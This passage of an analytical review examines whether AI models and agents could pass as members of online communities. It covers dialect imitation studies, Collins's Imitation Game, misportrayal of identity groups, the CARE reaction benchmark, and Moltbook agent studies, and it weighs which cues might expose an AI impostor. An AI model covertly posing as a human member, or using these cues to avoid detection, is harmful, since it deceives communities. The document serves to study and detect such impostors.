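| Original speaker or writer | 0.39 | −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.01 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.99 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
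| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.20 |

On the interviews, annotators rated all three models at least as highly as the real speakers for sounding like a Black American, though only GPT-4o mini's lead was statistically significant. On the tweets, GPT-4o mini and Mixtral scored significantly higher than the original tweets.

Scoring higher than the tweets was not much of an achievement, however, because annotators on average disagreed that the tweets contained AAE features at all. They rated the tweets (−0.57) about the same as National Public Radio interviews (−0.55), which the researchers had included as examples of mainstream English. Either the tweets contained little AAE, or the annotators could not recognise it in such short fragments. Sandoval and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that some AAE on social media comes from people who are not Black and are imitating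 or mocking it, so a few of the tweets may not have been authentic.

The interviews are a better benchmark, but their transcripts contained notes on things like laughter, which may have made real speech look odd on the page.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* also did not test whether models could pass as insiders. Its annotators judged one short passage at a time and did not have to say whether a person or a machine wrote it. Average ratings can hide bad cases too. One of Mixtral's continuations respelled "to" as "tuh" and "that" as "dat" and added "ya feel me" and "ya dig". An annotator agreed, at the top of the scale, that it mocked how some Black Americans speak.

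Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They had three models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 27B, write invented interviews and tweets in AAE, and counted seven grammatical features in them. They compared these counts with those from real interviews in the same collection Sandoval and colleagues used, and from tweets by accounts that probably belonged to AAE speakers.

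The models used most of the features less often than real speakers did, but they overused some. In the real interviews, "ain't" appeared in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with fewer than one for GPT-4o mini and about 254 for Gemma. Real speakers used multiple negatives in 515 of every 10,000 sentences, and GPT-4o mini used them in 23. But GPT-4o mini dropped forms of "to be" nearly twice as often as real speakers did. It used the habitual "be" less than half as often as people did in interviews, but about twice as often as people did in tweets.

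Some of these counts are less reliable than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report that their program for finding the habitual "be" was 99% accurate on sentences they had labelled by hand. But the construction appears in only about 0.3% of sentences, so a program that never found it would be right about 99.7% of the time. The counts of "ain't" are more reliable because finding it takes little more than a word search, and the gap in multiple negatives is too large for small errors to explain.

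Dunlap and McCoy also read 30 of the invented interviews themselves. The models often described absent fathers, gangs and poverty, with basketball or the army as a way out. The tone was still upbeat, especially in GPT-4o mini's text, which on average scored about twice as high for positive emotion as the human text. The researchers do not report reading a matching set of real interviews for themes, so it is unclear how much more often the models told such stories than real speakers did. The repetition is more revealing, since the same phrases recurred in interviews that were supposed to be with different people.

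### More typical than the real thing

One study found that annotators saw more AAE in the models' text than in real speech, while the other found that models mostly used too little of it. Different prompts partly explain why these results seem to conflict. Sandoval and colleagues gave their models real examples and a passage to continue. They report that without examples, all three models ignored instructions, refused, or gave replies that did not fit. Dunlap and McCoy gave their models no examples and asked for whole life stories, which leave far more room for stereotypes than continuing a passage does.

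The studies also measured different things. Dunlap and McCoy counted grammatical features, while annotators responded to the whole text, including spellings such as "dat" and phrases such as "you feel me". A text can have many such spellings and phrases but few multiple negatives. Readers may take it for strong AAE because it has the features people most readily associate with AAE, even though it lacks many of the ones speakers use most.

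An imitation of a dialect can seem more typical than the real thing. De Timmerman and colleagues found that only 14 of 100 real turns in African American English (AAE) conversations contained any of five well-known grammatical features, according to an automatic classifier. Suppose a real speaker uses these features in 14% of posts and an imitator puts one in every post. A reader who compares one post from each will usually find that the imitator's sounds more like AAE, because 86% of the speaker's posts contain none of the features. Over 50 posts, though, the speaker will use them in about seven and the imitator in all 50, so the imitator will begin to look like a caricature.

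So exaggeration raises the ratings of single passages, and a high rating does not mean that a model could keep up the voice on a forum for a month. Members who look through an account's history are more likely to notice the exaggeration than someone who reads one post. They would need to check whether the account ever talks plainly, as real members do, as well as whether it uses the right words.

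Models can also use too little dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues gave three small commercial models from 2025 five turns of real conversation between AAE speakers and asked them to write the next one, without mentioning dialect. Only 5 to 7.5% of the models' turns contained any of the five features, about half the rate in the real turns. The model that produced the fewest features was nonetheless very good at recognising them in other people's speech, with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1. When each model continued the same conversation 50 times, its replies also shared much of their wording, so several accounts run on one model might sound suspiciously alike.

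The researchers suspect that training pushes models towards mainstream English. Some of this is deliberate. Native-speaker linguists who worked on *DialectLLM* (2026) judged that a chatbot should understand dialect features but avoid producing many of them, as many as 90% of those listed in a large database of English varieties. De Timmerman and colleagues also describe a study in which speakers of African American English liked chatbots less the more features of that dialect the chatbots used. So a chatbot may use mainstream English because its makers want it to, which makes its usual output a poor guide to what the model could do.

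Fine-tuning can shift that default. *DiaLLM* (2026) trained a small Llama model on dialect and asked annotators to compare its text with the ordinary version's. Excluding ties, annotators found the fine-tuned version more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for British English. Australian features were harder for them to notice. The ordinary version barely used dialect, so "more dialectal" is a low bar, and each variety had only two annotators.

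Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also affect how authentic its dialect seems. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared two Cockney versions of the same short text. A human translator respelled nearly everything to suggest the accent, while GPT-4 used mostly ordinary spelling with expressions like "geezer" and "knickers in a twist". Changing the labels for who wrote each version shifted people's choice of the more authentic one by 11.6 percentage points, and shifted AI models' choices much more. So once members suspect that an account is run by an AI, its dialect may start to sound fake to them for that reason alone.

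None of these studies tested the best models of late 2026, or asked AAE speakers to pick out AI accounts in their own communities. They show that older, mostly small models could write short passages that Black American readers found convincing, but that the same kind of model produced stereotypes when it had to invent a whole person. Newer models may well have better grammar, but it is still unknown whether they can vary it from one post to the next as a real speaker does.

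### New slang

Slang helps a group recognize its members only while outsiders don't know it, and outsiders now learn it quickly. "Gyatt" began in African American English as an exclamation, apparently a pronunciation of "goddamn". By 2022 streamers and TikTok users had spread it to teenagers of every background, and it had acquired a second meaning, a woman with large buttocks. Using the word today shows little more than that a person spends time online, though using it only in the older sense might be better evidence of membership.

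Even older models understood a good deal of slang. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, with no special training, detected slang and inferred which group it came from about as well as smaller models trained for the task. But understanding a word already in use is easier than using a new one as members do, and a slang dictionary is little help in learning who may say a word to whom.

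Tests have begun to focus on words too new for a model to have seen often. *KoNeoBench* (2026) tests how well models understand new Korean words, and *KoAGE* (2026) treats knowing such a word, learning it and coining one as separate abilities. Learning matters most on a forum, because a model on its own may not know a word that appeared after its training ended, but an AI agent that reads the threads every day sees the word as soon as the other members do. A new term will therefore probably catch only an agent that has not been reading the threads or cannot work out the meaning from a few examples.

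## Answering from experience one has not had

Someone who has learned an aquarium forum's slang but has never kept fish may still reveal that he is an outsider when a member asks him what went wrong with his first tank. Even so, people who have spent years listening to practitioners can often answer such questions convincingly, an ability the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise.

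### Between book knowledge and skill

*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, describes their ranking of expertise. The lowest level is "beer-mat" knowledge, which is enough for a pub quiz. Knowledge from popular books ranks higher, and knowledge from research papers higher still. Next is interactional expertise, which people get by talking with practitioners. The highest level is contributory expertise, the skill of someone who can do the work and add to the field.

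Reading cannot fully replace experience because practitioners know things that nobody has written down yet. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Groups with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and a visitor could learn to do the same without knowing why it mattered. Readers could find the explanation only later, once it became widely known.

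Collins developed the idea while studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. He first interviewed them in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. He writes in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus, but he could talk physics over dinner.

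*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already cut noise to the level that the 4-kilometre detector needed, so only scaling up remained. Collins, who could not have built either machine, knew to ask whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a set-up the big detector would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could bring noise of its own, though he thought such noise was a matter of hard work and not a fundamental obstacle.

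### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game that inspired Turing. The judge and one hidden player belong to a group, such as churchgoers or football fans, while a second hidden player only pretends to. The judge types several questions, compares the hidden players' answers to each, and then says which player is the real member.

The judge can ask directly about experience. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* gives the example of a straight person posing as gay who has to say what it was like to come out to their parents.

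Collins played the game himself in the mid-2000s. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them by email. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. The result was impressive, but the judges compared only one set of answers with one physicist's and could not ask follow-up questions.

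In 2015, after several years of spending much less time with the physicists, Collins tried a larger test. He and eight other people answered eight new questions. Markers who didn't know who had written each answer gave it one to four points, for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
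|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as fellow specialists, and well above astronomers and astrophysicists in their own department. But social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone similar marks. Whether an impostor succeeds therefore depends partly on who is judging.

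The test also showed that interactional expertise goes out of date. One question was why a future detector would be underground. Collins thought the physicists had got it wrong, but his own answer was ten years out of date. He believed the main problem was wind changing the density of the air, while physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A language model's knowledge can become outdated in the same way.

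In the best-known result, blind people passed as sighted about 80% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only about 15% of the time, according to Collins, quoted in Cardiff University's *Masquerade* (2013). He says this is because blind people have spent their lives talking to sighted people, while most sighted people have rarely talked to blind people. The article gives neither the number of games nor the definition of a pass. If the judge had to choose, even a perfect imitator would succeed only half the time, so the 80% presumably includes games in which the judge was unsure.

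Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The modified imitation game*, asked blind and sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once as themselves and once as a member of the other group. Other people then judged which descriptions were genuine. The judges included blind people, sighted specialists who work with blind people on getting around, and sighted people who seldom met anyone blind. The researchers found evidence that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with its members.

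### How far talk alone can take someone

Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which has two premises. The first is that a person can learn how a group talks about a practice without taking part in it. Players had to play tennis to develop their way of talking about it, but someone who has never held a racket can learn it from them. The second is that immersion in the talk is enough to fully understand the practice, because the talk conveys the group's unspoken judgements as well as its facts. If both are true, no language-only test can tell a fully immersed outsider from a practitioner, even though the outsider could not play tennis as well.

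Collins and Evans's first evidence for the hypothesis was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's description of Madeleine, a woman who had been severely disabled from birth and could do very little with her body, yet spoke fluently about the world. They admit that this evidence is weak, since Sacks was not studying their question. They did not really believe the hypothesis when they began testing blind people in 2007, and were surprised not to find the point where it failed. They now think it needs changing to allow for conditions that affect a child's early brain development.

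The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Its defenders can explain an outsider's failure by saying he had not spent enough time with the group, and critics can explain a pass by saying he had picked up some of the practice along the way. To settle this, researchers would need to measure immersion separately from success in the game.

Another objection is that the game leaves out questions that could expose an impostor. In Collins's test, the rules banned mathematics, nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised his PhD, and the organisers edited out obvious stylistic clues. The reviewer in Physics World pointed out that a mathematical problem would have exposed Collins at once. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not calculate when they talk in meetings or judge grant proposals, and that many do not need mathematics at all. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave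 physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

The ban makes sense if calculating is part of the practice, because the hypothesis concerns only talk. But if every question that exposes an outsider counts as practice, the hypothesis becomes true by definition. Members of a real community can ask whatever they like, but they would still need to choose questions that suit the suspect, since a mathematical problem that stumped Collins would be unlikely to expose a current language model.

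Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object that the game is too strict a test because it excludes people who know a field well enough to be useful to it but could not pass as practitioners. Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass. Either way, failing the game does not show that a person knows little about the group.

Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, call it an illusion that minorities tend to imitate majorities better than majorities imitate minorities. They argue that results depend on whether a group actively maintains itself or is only a category that people happen to fall into. Sighted people, for example, seldom meet as sighted people or discuss what sets them apart. A sighted judge may therefore have few good questions to ask, which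 would make it easy to pass as sighted. Blind judges, by contrast, may know exactly what a sighted pretender will get wrong.

Collins's marks support part of this argument, since expert markers separated the same answers far better than inexperienced ones did. Minority players also do not always pass easily. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes earlier games in which even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. But "illusory" seems too strong for blindness, because blind people hear far more from sighted people than sighted people hear from them. Both better imitation and weaker questions probably contributed to the 80%.

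On this view, a busy aquarium forum is better able to catch an impostor than a loose group such as parents or people from Ohio, because the forum's members have spent years comparing their experiences with the same problems.

### Collins's case against computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could never be intelligent without bodies like ours. Collins disagreed, because Madeleine had learned to talk about things her body could not do. He thought computers would fail instead because nobody could socialise them. They could not grow up in a community and learn from its conversation, as Madeleine had.

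Language models make that position harder to hold, since they learn from an enormous amount of what people have written to one another. Collins and Thorne accept that neural networks, the technology behind these models, come much closer to being part of human society than earlier programs did. They now argue that models learn mainly from writing, while experts settle many questions in conversation, in small groups closed to outsiders.

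Collins and Thorne illustrate this with a paper that Collins once sent to several gravitational-wave physicists. It was by a physics professor and looked professional, but the physicists decided not to pursue it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and some recognised a familiar kind of attack on relativity. They had learned what to ignore by talking with colleagues for years. A model might also reject the paper based on patterns in published text, but Collins and Thorne doubt that physicists would trust those patterns to tell a crank from an unknown Einstein.

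In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up a deliberately impossible discovery, in which LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a system. A gravitational-wave physicist would presumably have objected to both errors. However, the researchers had asked for a write-up rather than a check, so the models may have accepted the story because they were following instructions.

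This test shows a weakness that members of any community could look for. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, complains that ChatGPT gives fabrications as fluently as facts. An impostor who never says "that can't be right" about an impossible tank or motorcycle may sound fluent but inexperienced. Newer models may do better, and many real beginners would also miss the problem.

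Collins and Thorne also concede that they can imagine placing a language model in an expert community, where it could pick up understanding from the members' speech as Collins did. They say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins passed without one.

The objection is weaker still for online groups, whose members communicate mostly in writing. An AI agent on a forum can read every thread, including those from years ago, which few newcomers do. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation, but only between people who already know each other from meeting in person, and many forum members have never met. An agent on such a forum misses what members say in private or at meet-ups, and what they never think to write down.

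### Text about a group and text by its members

Even a model that has read a great deal about a group may have learned much of it from outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, explain that this happens because internet text seldom comes with a label saying who wrote it. A blind woman who posts about immigration or football usually has no reason to mention that she is blind. Text that does mention blindness is often about blind people and may well be by a sighted person. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people say about blindness.

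The researchers tested this on four models in the summer of 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They were concerned that companies and scientists were using models in place of people in surveys. Their 3,200 human participants covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The models answered under the same identities, and the researchers measured which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

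They used six measures of similarity. One represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and checked whether the nearest human answer came from a real member or an imitator. Others compared the words used, or sorted the answers into a few categories and compared the results.

One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two other questions asked for opinions that a person's identity might affect, such as views on immigration, which gave 48 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers resembled the imitations in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z,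 and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said that it could not fully see "images of crowds at the border". Someone who has lived with poor sight for decades is unlikely to mention their eyesight when asked about immigration law.

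Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. For instance, White Americans seldom mention being White, while other people may. This fits some of the results, but the instructions could also explain them. The models and the human imitators were both told to take on an identity, which may have led them to emphasize it regardless of what text the models had learned from. Real members had no such reason to emphasize theirs. The 24 comparisons also provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would, because each set of answers was used in six of them.

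The study also found that models flatten groups, giving answers that vary less than those of real members. The researchers measured this by counting distinct answers and comparing how much the answers differed in wording and meaning. They attribute it to training, which rewards models for predicting the most likely text and so favours common answers. Flattening is a serious problem in surveys, which need to capture the range of opinion. It may matter less for a single impostor, who can go undetected for some time by giving typical opinions.

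All four models are now obsolete, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would score. Wang and colleagues expected the same faults in newer models trained in the same way, but made no prediction about models trained differently. Later work suggests that models still had trouble with individual differences. Wellyanto and colleagues describe 19 studies that built "digital twins" of people, each from more than 500 of the person's survey answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The twins did only slightly better than a model given no information about the individual.

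### Language models as pretenders

Researchers have also used language models as the pretender in the Imitation Game. In the pilot study *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers asked whatever they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation but fell short on bodily experience. Segersven and Henttonen recount that it could produce climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

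This does not show that a pretender needs a body. If the strong interactional hypothesis is right, a person who had listened to climbers for years could talk convincingly about fear without having climbed. ChatGPT-4 may have learned from too little of that talk, or it may have sounded too much like a helpful assistant. It dates from 2023, so a newer model might do better.

A newer model did well in Finland. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. Each judge could ask the model and another participant anything. The researchers expected the model to struggle because there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs considerably from formal written Finnish. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

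Guessing would produce this result, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. Even if judges who reached a verdict had a true accuracy of 65%, a result like this would not be very surprising.

The judges' reasons are more informative. The judges explained their choice after each question, and the researchers sorted 178 explanations by the kind of evidence used. They scored each kind from −1, if every judgement that used it was wrong, to 1, if every one was right.

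| What the judge relied on | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| A personal self, such as memories, feelings or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did worse than chance. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 cases and were right in only 2. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player said, in colloquial Finnish, not to worry so much about what others think. The other said to take up exercise sooner and buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first as human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb, and ignored the more specific advice in the second.

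In earlier Imitation Games between people, language was the most reliable evidence, because human outsiders made mistakes in a group's way of talking. A member who learned to catch human impostors by their language could therefore be misled by relying on it when the impostor is a model.

Asking about personal experience helped only a little, and judges who did so were less confident in their final verdicts. The researchers initially disagreed on how to classify 39% of the explanations, so small differences between scores may not mean much. The 14 judgements based on physical surroundings are too few to show whether the climbers' most useful question has stopped working.

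A memory is also hard for a stranger to check. Two Finns who have never met have no shared childhood to compare, so almost any plausible answer will do. But climbers who know the same rock face can test each other by asking where the holds are, and forum regulars can ask about a bad batch of filters they all bought.

Friends should have an even greater advantage, as they did in the Individual Turing Test, where they most often recognised a volunteer's real answers among simulated ones. The result was less clear when Wellyanto and colleagues added to their game between friends a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. In 20 rounds, a friend or colleague chatted with both the researcher and the system, and picked the researcher 13 times. In 10 other rounds, the system and a friend both pretended to be the researcher, and the judges preferred the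 system 7 times. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. But the players again had to keep to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, which left little room for the personal questions a friend would normally ask.

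## Knowing how a group reacts and how its language changes

Members can test what a newcomer remembers of a shared past, and they can also watch how the newcomer responds to what is happening in the group now. Community norms are members' shared expectations about what to say and how to say it. They shift over time, and people often follow them without being able to state them. Suppose the regulars of an aquarium forum usually joke about tank disasters, but nobody jokes when a power cut kills the fish that one of them has bred for ten years. The forum's rules don't cover this, and an impostor who has noticed only the joking may well make a joke.

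Some norms concern small points of wording. On r/asoiaf, a Reddit group about George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, "book!Sansa" means the character Sansa as she appears in the novels rather than in the television series. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) give this example in *From Utterances to Networks*, a study of slang in 54 Reddit groups whose moderators keep glossaries. The study suggests that using a term in many different contexts may help it spread but make it harder for new users to learn.

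Events can change a group's language quickly. In 2021, a fight between small investors and hedge funds over GameStop shares brought many new users to r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit group about risky trading, and members began adopting slang faster. The study that describes this case uses it only as an illustration, since its data end in 2018.

### Beer drinkers who stopped keeping up

In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues tracked the language of two beer-review sites and their members. According to the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), the study found that newcomers first aligned with the community's language, then at some point stopped adapting. The sites' language kept changing, so it moved away from theirs.

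According to the blog post *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, members typically became less inclined to pick up new terms about a third of the way through their time on the site, whether that was one year or ten. They kept using the terms that had been new when they joined.

A moderator cannot use that fraction directly, because nobody knows when a member is a third of the way through her time on the site until she has left. But the researchers used the pattern to estimate early on how long a member would stay. The cause of the pattern is uncertain. People may settle into habits, or those who will leave early may lose interest early and stop paying attention to how others write.

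To measure how well a post fitted the site's current language, they built a statistical model from each month's posts. The model estimates how likely each word is to follow the one before it. A post's score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of its word pairs:

score = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *P*(pair *i*)

Here *N* is the number of word pairs in the post, and *P* is the probability of each pair under that month's model. The score rises as the post's wording becomes less like that of the month's other posts.

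If a post has only two word pairs, each with a probability of 1/4, each pair contributes 2 bits, and the average is 2. If the probabilities are 1/4 and 1/64, the pairs contribute 2 and 6 bits, and the average is 4. A pair that nobody used that month would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so models of this kind assign such pairs a small probability.

One odd phrase raises the score of a short post much more than that of a long one. If a post has ten word pairs, nine worth 2 bits each and one, the name of an obscure brewery, worth 12, it averages 3 bits per pair. A post of a hundred pairs with the same odd pair and the rest worth 2 bits averages only 2.1. The score depends on subject as well as style, so a regular who reviews a very unusual beer may look like an outsider in that post.

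The beer drinkers' second stage creates a larger problem for using the score to find impostors. If a member's favourite phrase had a probability of 1/4 when she joined and has one of 1/64 now, it has gone from 2 bits to 6 even though her own language has not changed. Her posts may be as far from the site's current language as an outsider's, so distance alone does not identify an impostor.

Comparing a post with those from earlier months as well might separate the veteran from an outsider. The veteran's posts should fit the months in which she learned to write there, while an outsider's may not fit any month well. But a language model trained on the site's old posts could also resemble a member from years ago. The account's age would then be useful evidence. It is odd for posts from a week-old account to read like those of a member from 2015, though people sometimes return to a forum under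 a new name.

A low score does not prove membership either. A post made of the site's most common phrases would score lower than most genuine posts, because real members sometimes say unusual things. Language models tend towards common wording, so one that could imitate the site's language well might write more typical posts than its members do, as happened with some imitations of dialect.

### Reacting to the news

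Word pairs capture habits of phrasing, but they don't show whether someone mocks a story that everyone else finds sad. In *Modeling Community Attitude through Reaction Tone*, Wen and Ma (2026) tested whether models can reproduce a group's reactions to particular events. They call the test Community-Aware Reaction Evaluation (CARE).

The researchers began with English-language Reddit posts from 2020 that mentioned the coronavirus and linked to a news article. They chose 207 groups that discussed the pandemic through most of the year and often shared the same articles as one another. From each group they took at most one post per quarter, which gave 825 posts linking to 818 articles. They treated each post's most upvoted top-level comments, up to five, as the group's reaction, collecting 3,749 comments in all. The upvotes make these comments a reasonable guide to what each group approved of,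 although the most upvoted comments may be wittier or angrier than what members usually write.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote one comment on each story. In one condition, the model received the headline and the article's first 500 characters. In the other, it also received the name of the Reddit group and an instruction to write as a member.

GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real or simulated, with a single adjective such as "sarcastic" or "weary". Three people checked its labels on one real comment from each group, and each accepted at least 95% of the labels. The researchers also sorted the tones by attitude, scoring them 1 for positive, −1 for negative and 0 for neutral or mixed.

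The table gives the results for all 825 posts. "Tone match" is the share of simulated comments whose tone matched at least one real comment on the same post. "Tone profile gap" compares the overall mix of tones in the simulated and real comments across all posts, with 0 for identical mixes. "Attitude bias" is the average error in attitude, so a negative figure means that the simulated comments were more negative than the real ones. "Attitude error" is the typical size of the error on a single post, in either direction. "Attitude correlation" shows how well the model ranked the posts from the most negative reactions to the most positive, with 1 being perfect.

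| Measure | Gemini, article only | Gemini, with group name | GPT-5, article only | GPT-5, with group name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone match | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Tone profile gap | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Attitude bias | −0.14 | −0.08 | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Attitude error | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Attitude correlation | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Telling Gemini the group's name brought its overall mix of tones closer to the real one and reduced its gloomy bias, but did not improve its reactions to individual stories. With the name, it matched a real tone on 33% of posts, down from 37% without it, and its typical error in attitude grew slightly. The drop is only about 30 of 825 posts and could be partly chance, so it is safer to conclude that the name did not help on individual stories than that it did harm.

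A model can match a group's overall mix of reactions but get individual reactions wrong, because the mix doesn't show which reaction went with which story. Suppose the aquarium forum mocks half of the stories it reads, such as one about a crooked shelf, and mourns the other half, such as one about dead fish. A model that reversed every reaction would still match the overall mix.

The split between profile and single reactions was clearest on the 191 posts where the real reactions were not negative overall. On those posts, Gemini's profile gap fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and it produced 48% of the group's different tones at least once, up from 37%. But its tone match fell from 24% to 18%.

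GPT-5's overall mix of tones, by contrast, moved slightly further from the real one when it was given the group's name. But it became somewhat better at ranking stories by how warmly the group would receive them, a statistically significant improvement. It was too positive both with and without the name, which fits the earlier finding that models' replies on social media are too nice. Gemini may have matched the group more closely partly because it tended to sound negative. Real reactions were negative on 634 of the 825 posts, so a model that always sounded negative would usually have the right attitude.

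The results behind these averages vary widely between groups. When Gemini was given a group's name, it matched tones better in some groups and worse in about as many others. GPT-5 got worse in more groups than it improved in. Wen and Ma decline to guess which kinds of group fare worse, because they do not know all 207 well enough.

The tone match is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Members of a group disagree, so even a regular member would often react in a tone that none of the top five comments shared. If real members matched only 45% of the time, for example, Gemini's 37% would be quite good. The measure may also be too strict about wording. If it requires the same adjective, as the name "exact match" suggests, a snarky comment would not match a sarcastic one. Because GPT-5 labelled the tones, any tendency to mislabel comments as sarcastic would affect the results for both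 models, including its own.

The test may have been easier because the events were old. Both models came out in 2025 and had probably been trained on a good deal of text about the pandemic, possibly including some of these threads. They would not have this advantage with a new event.

In another way, the test was harder than taking part in a real forum. The researchers gave the models only the group's name, with no fine-tuning and none of the group's earlier threads. A person asked to react like a member of a group he had never read would also fall back on a rough idea of its mood. CARE therefore shows that these two models need more than a group's name to react like its members, but it does not test what an agent could do after reading the forum.

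### Whether AI agents adapt once inside

Human newcomers on the beer sites learned by taking part. The largest body of evidence on whether AI agents do the same comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style network that opened in January 2026 and admits only AI agents as members. People set up the agents, which then post, comment and vote in forums organized by topic.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed 100 days of activity by about 179,000 agents. They concentrated on 42 active forums and measured how similar in meaning the posts in each forum were. Posts in 23 of the forums became more alike over time, significantly so in 12, while posts in 8 others became significantly less alike. The forums' vocabularies also became more different from one another. For example, a forum about infrastructure for agents moved from general technical terms towards the language of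 regulation.

The paper concludes that forums developed their own language because suitable agents joined and stayed, and that the agents themselves hardly changed. On a human forum, posts growing more alike might suggest that members were learning from each other. But agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not become significantly more similar to one another in any of the forums where this happened. Newcomers already fitted in when they arrived. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity between a newcomer's first post and the forum it had joined was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Agents whose posts were more typical of their forum also stayed a little longer, 3.7 weeks on average instead of 3.4.

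The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A first post in a cybersecurity forum will usually be about cybersecurity, which alone makes it more similar to that forum than to one about philosophy. The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by comparing agents' public profiles with the forums they joined, and found that profiles explained under 6% of the variation in how well first posts fitted the forum. But an agent with a vague profile can still read a forum's name and latest threads and write a post to suit them. It would then seem to have been compatible before it arrived, although it had adapted before posting. Human newcomers who read a forum for a month before posting would look the same.

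The test on long-standing agents found that they did not grow more alike, but this does not show that they failed to follow the forum's changing vocabulary. People in a group can all switch from one term to another in the same month without becoming more similar to each other.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for adaptation more directly and found almost none. They split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an earlier and a later half. The later posts were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it, and the most active agents changed least. Agents did not seem to learn from votes either. After a run of posts, an agent's next posts moved no closer to the ones in that run with the most votes than they did when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's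 later posts more like that post.

A human newcomer whose jokes kept losing votes would probably stop making them. If agents on human forums are as unresponsive as those on Moltbook, members could look for accounts that keep making the same mistake after others object. Stubborn people also do this, as did the beer drinkers in their later years.

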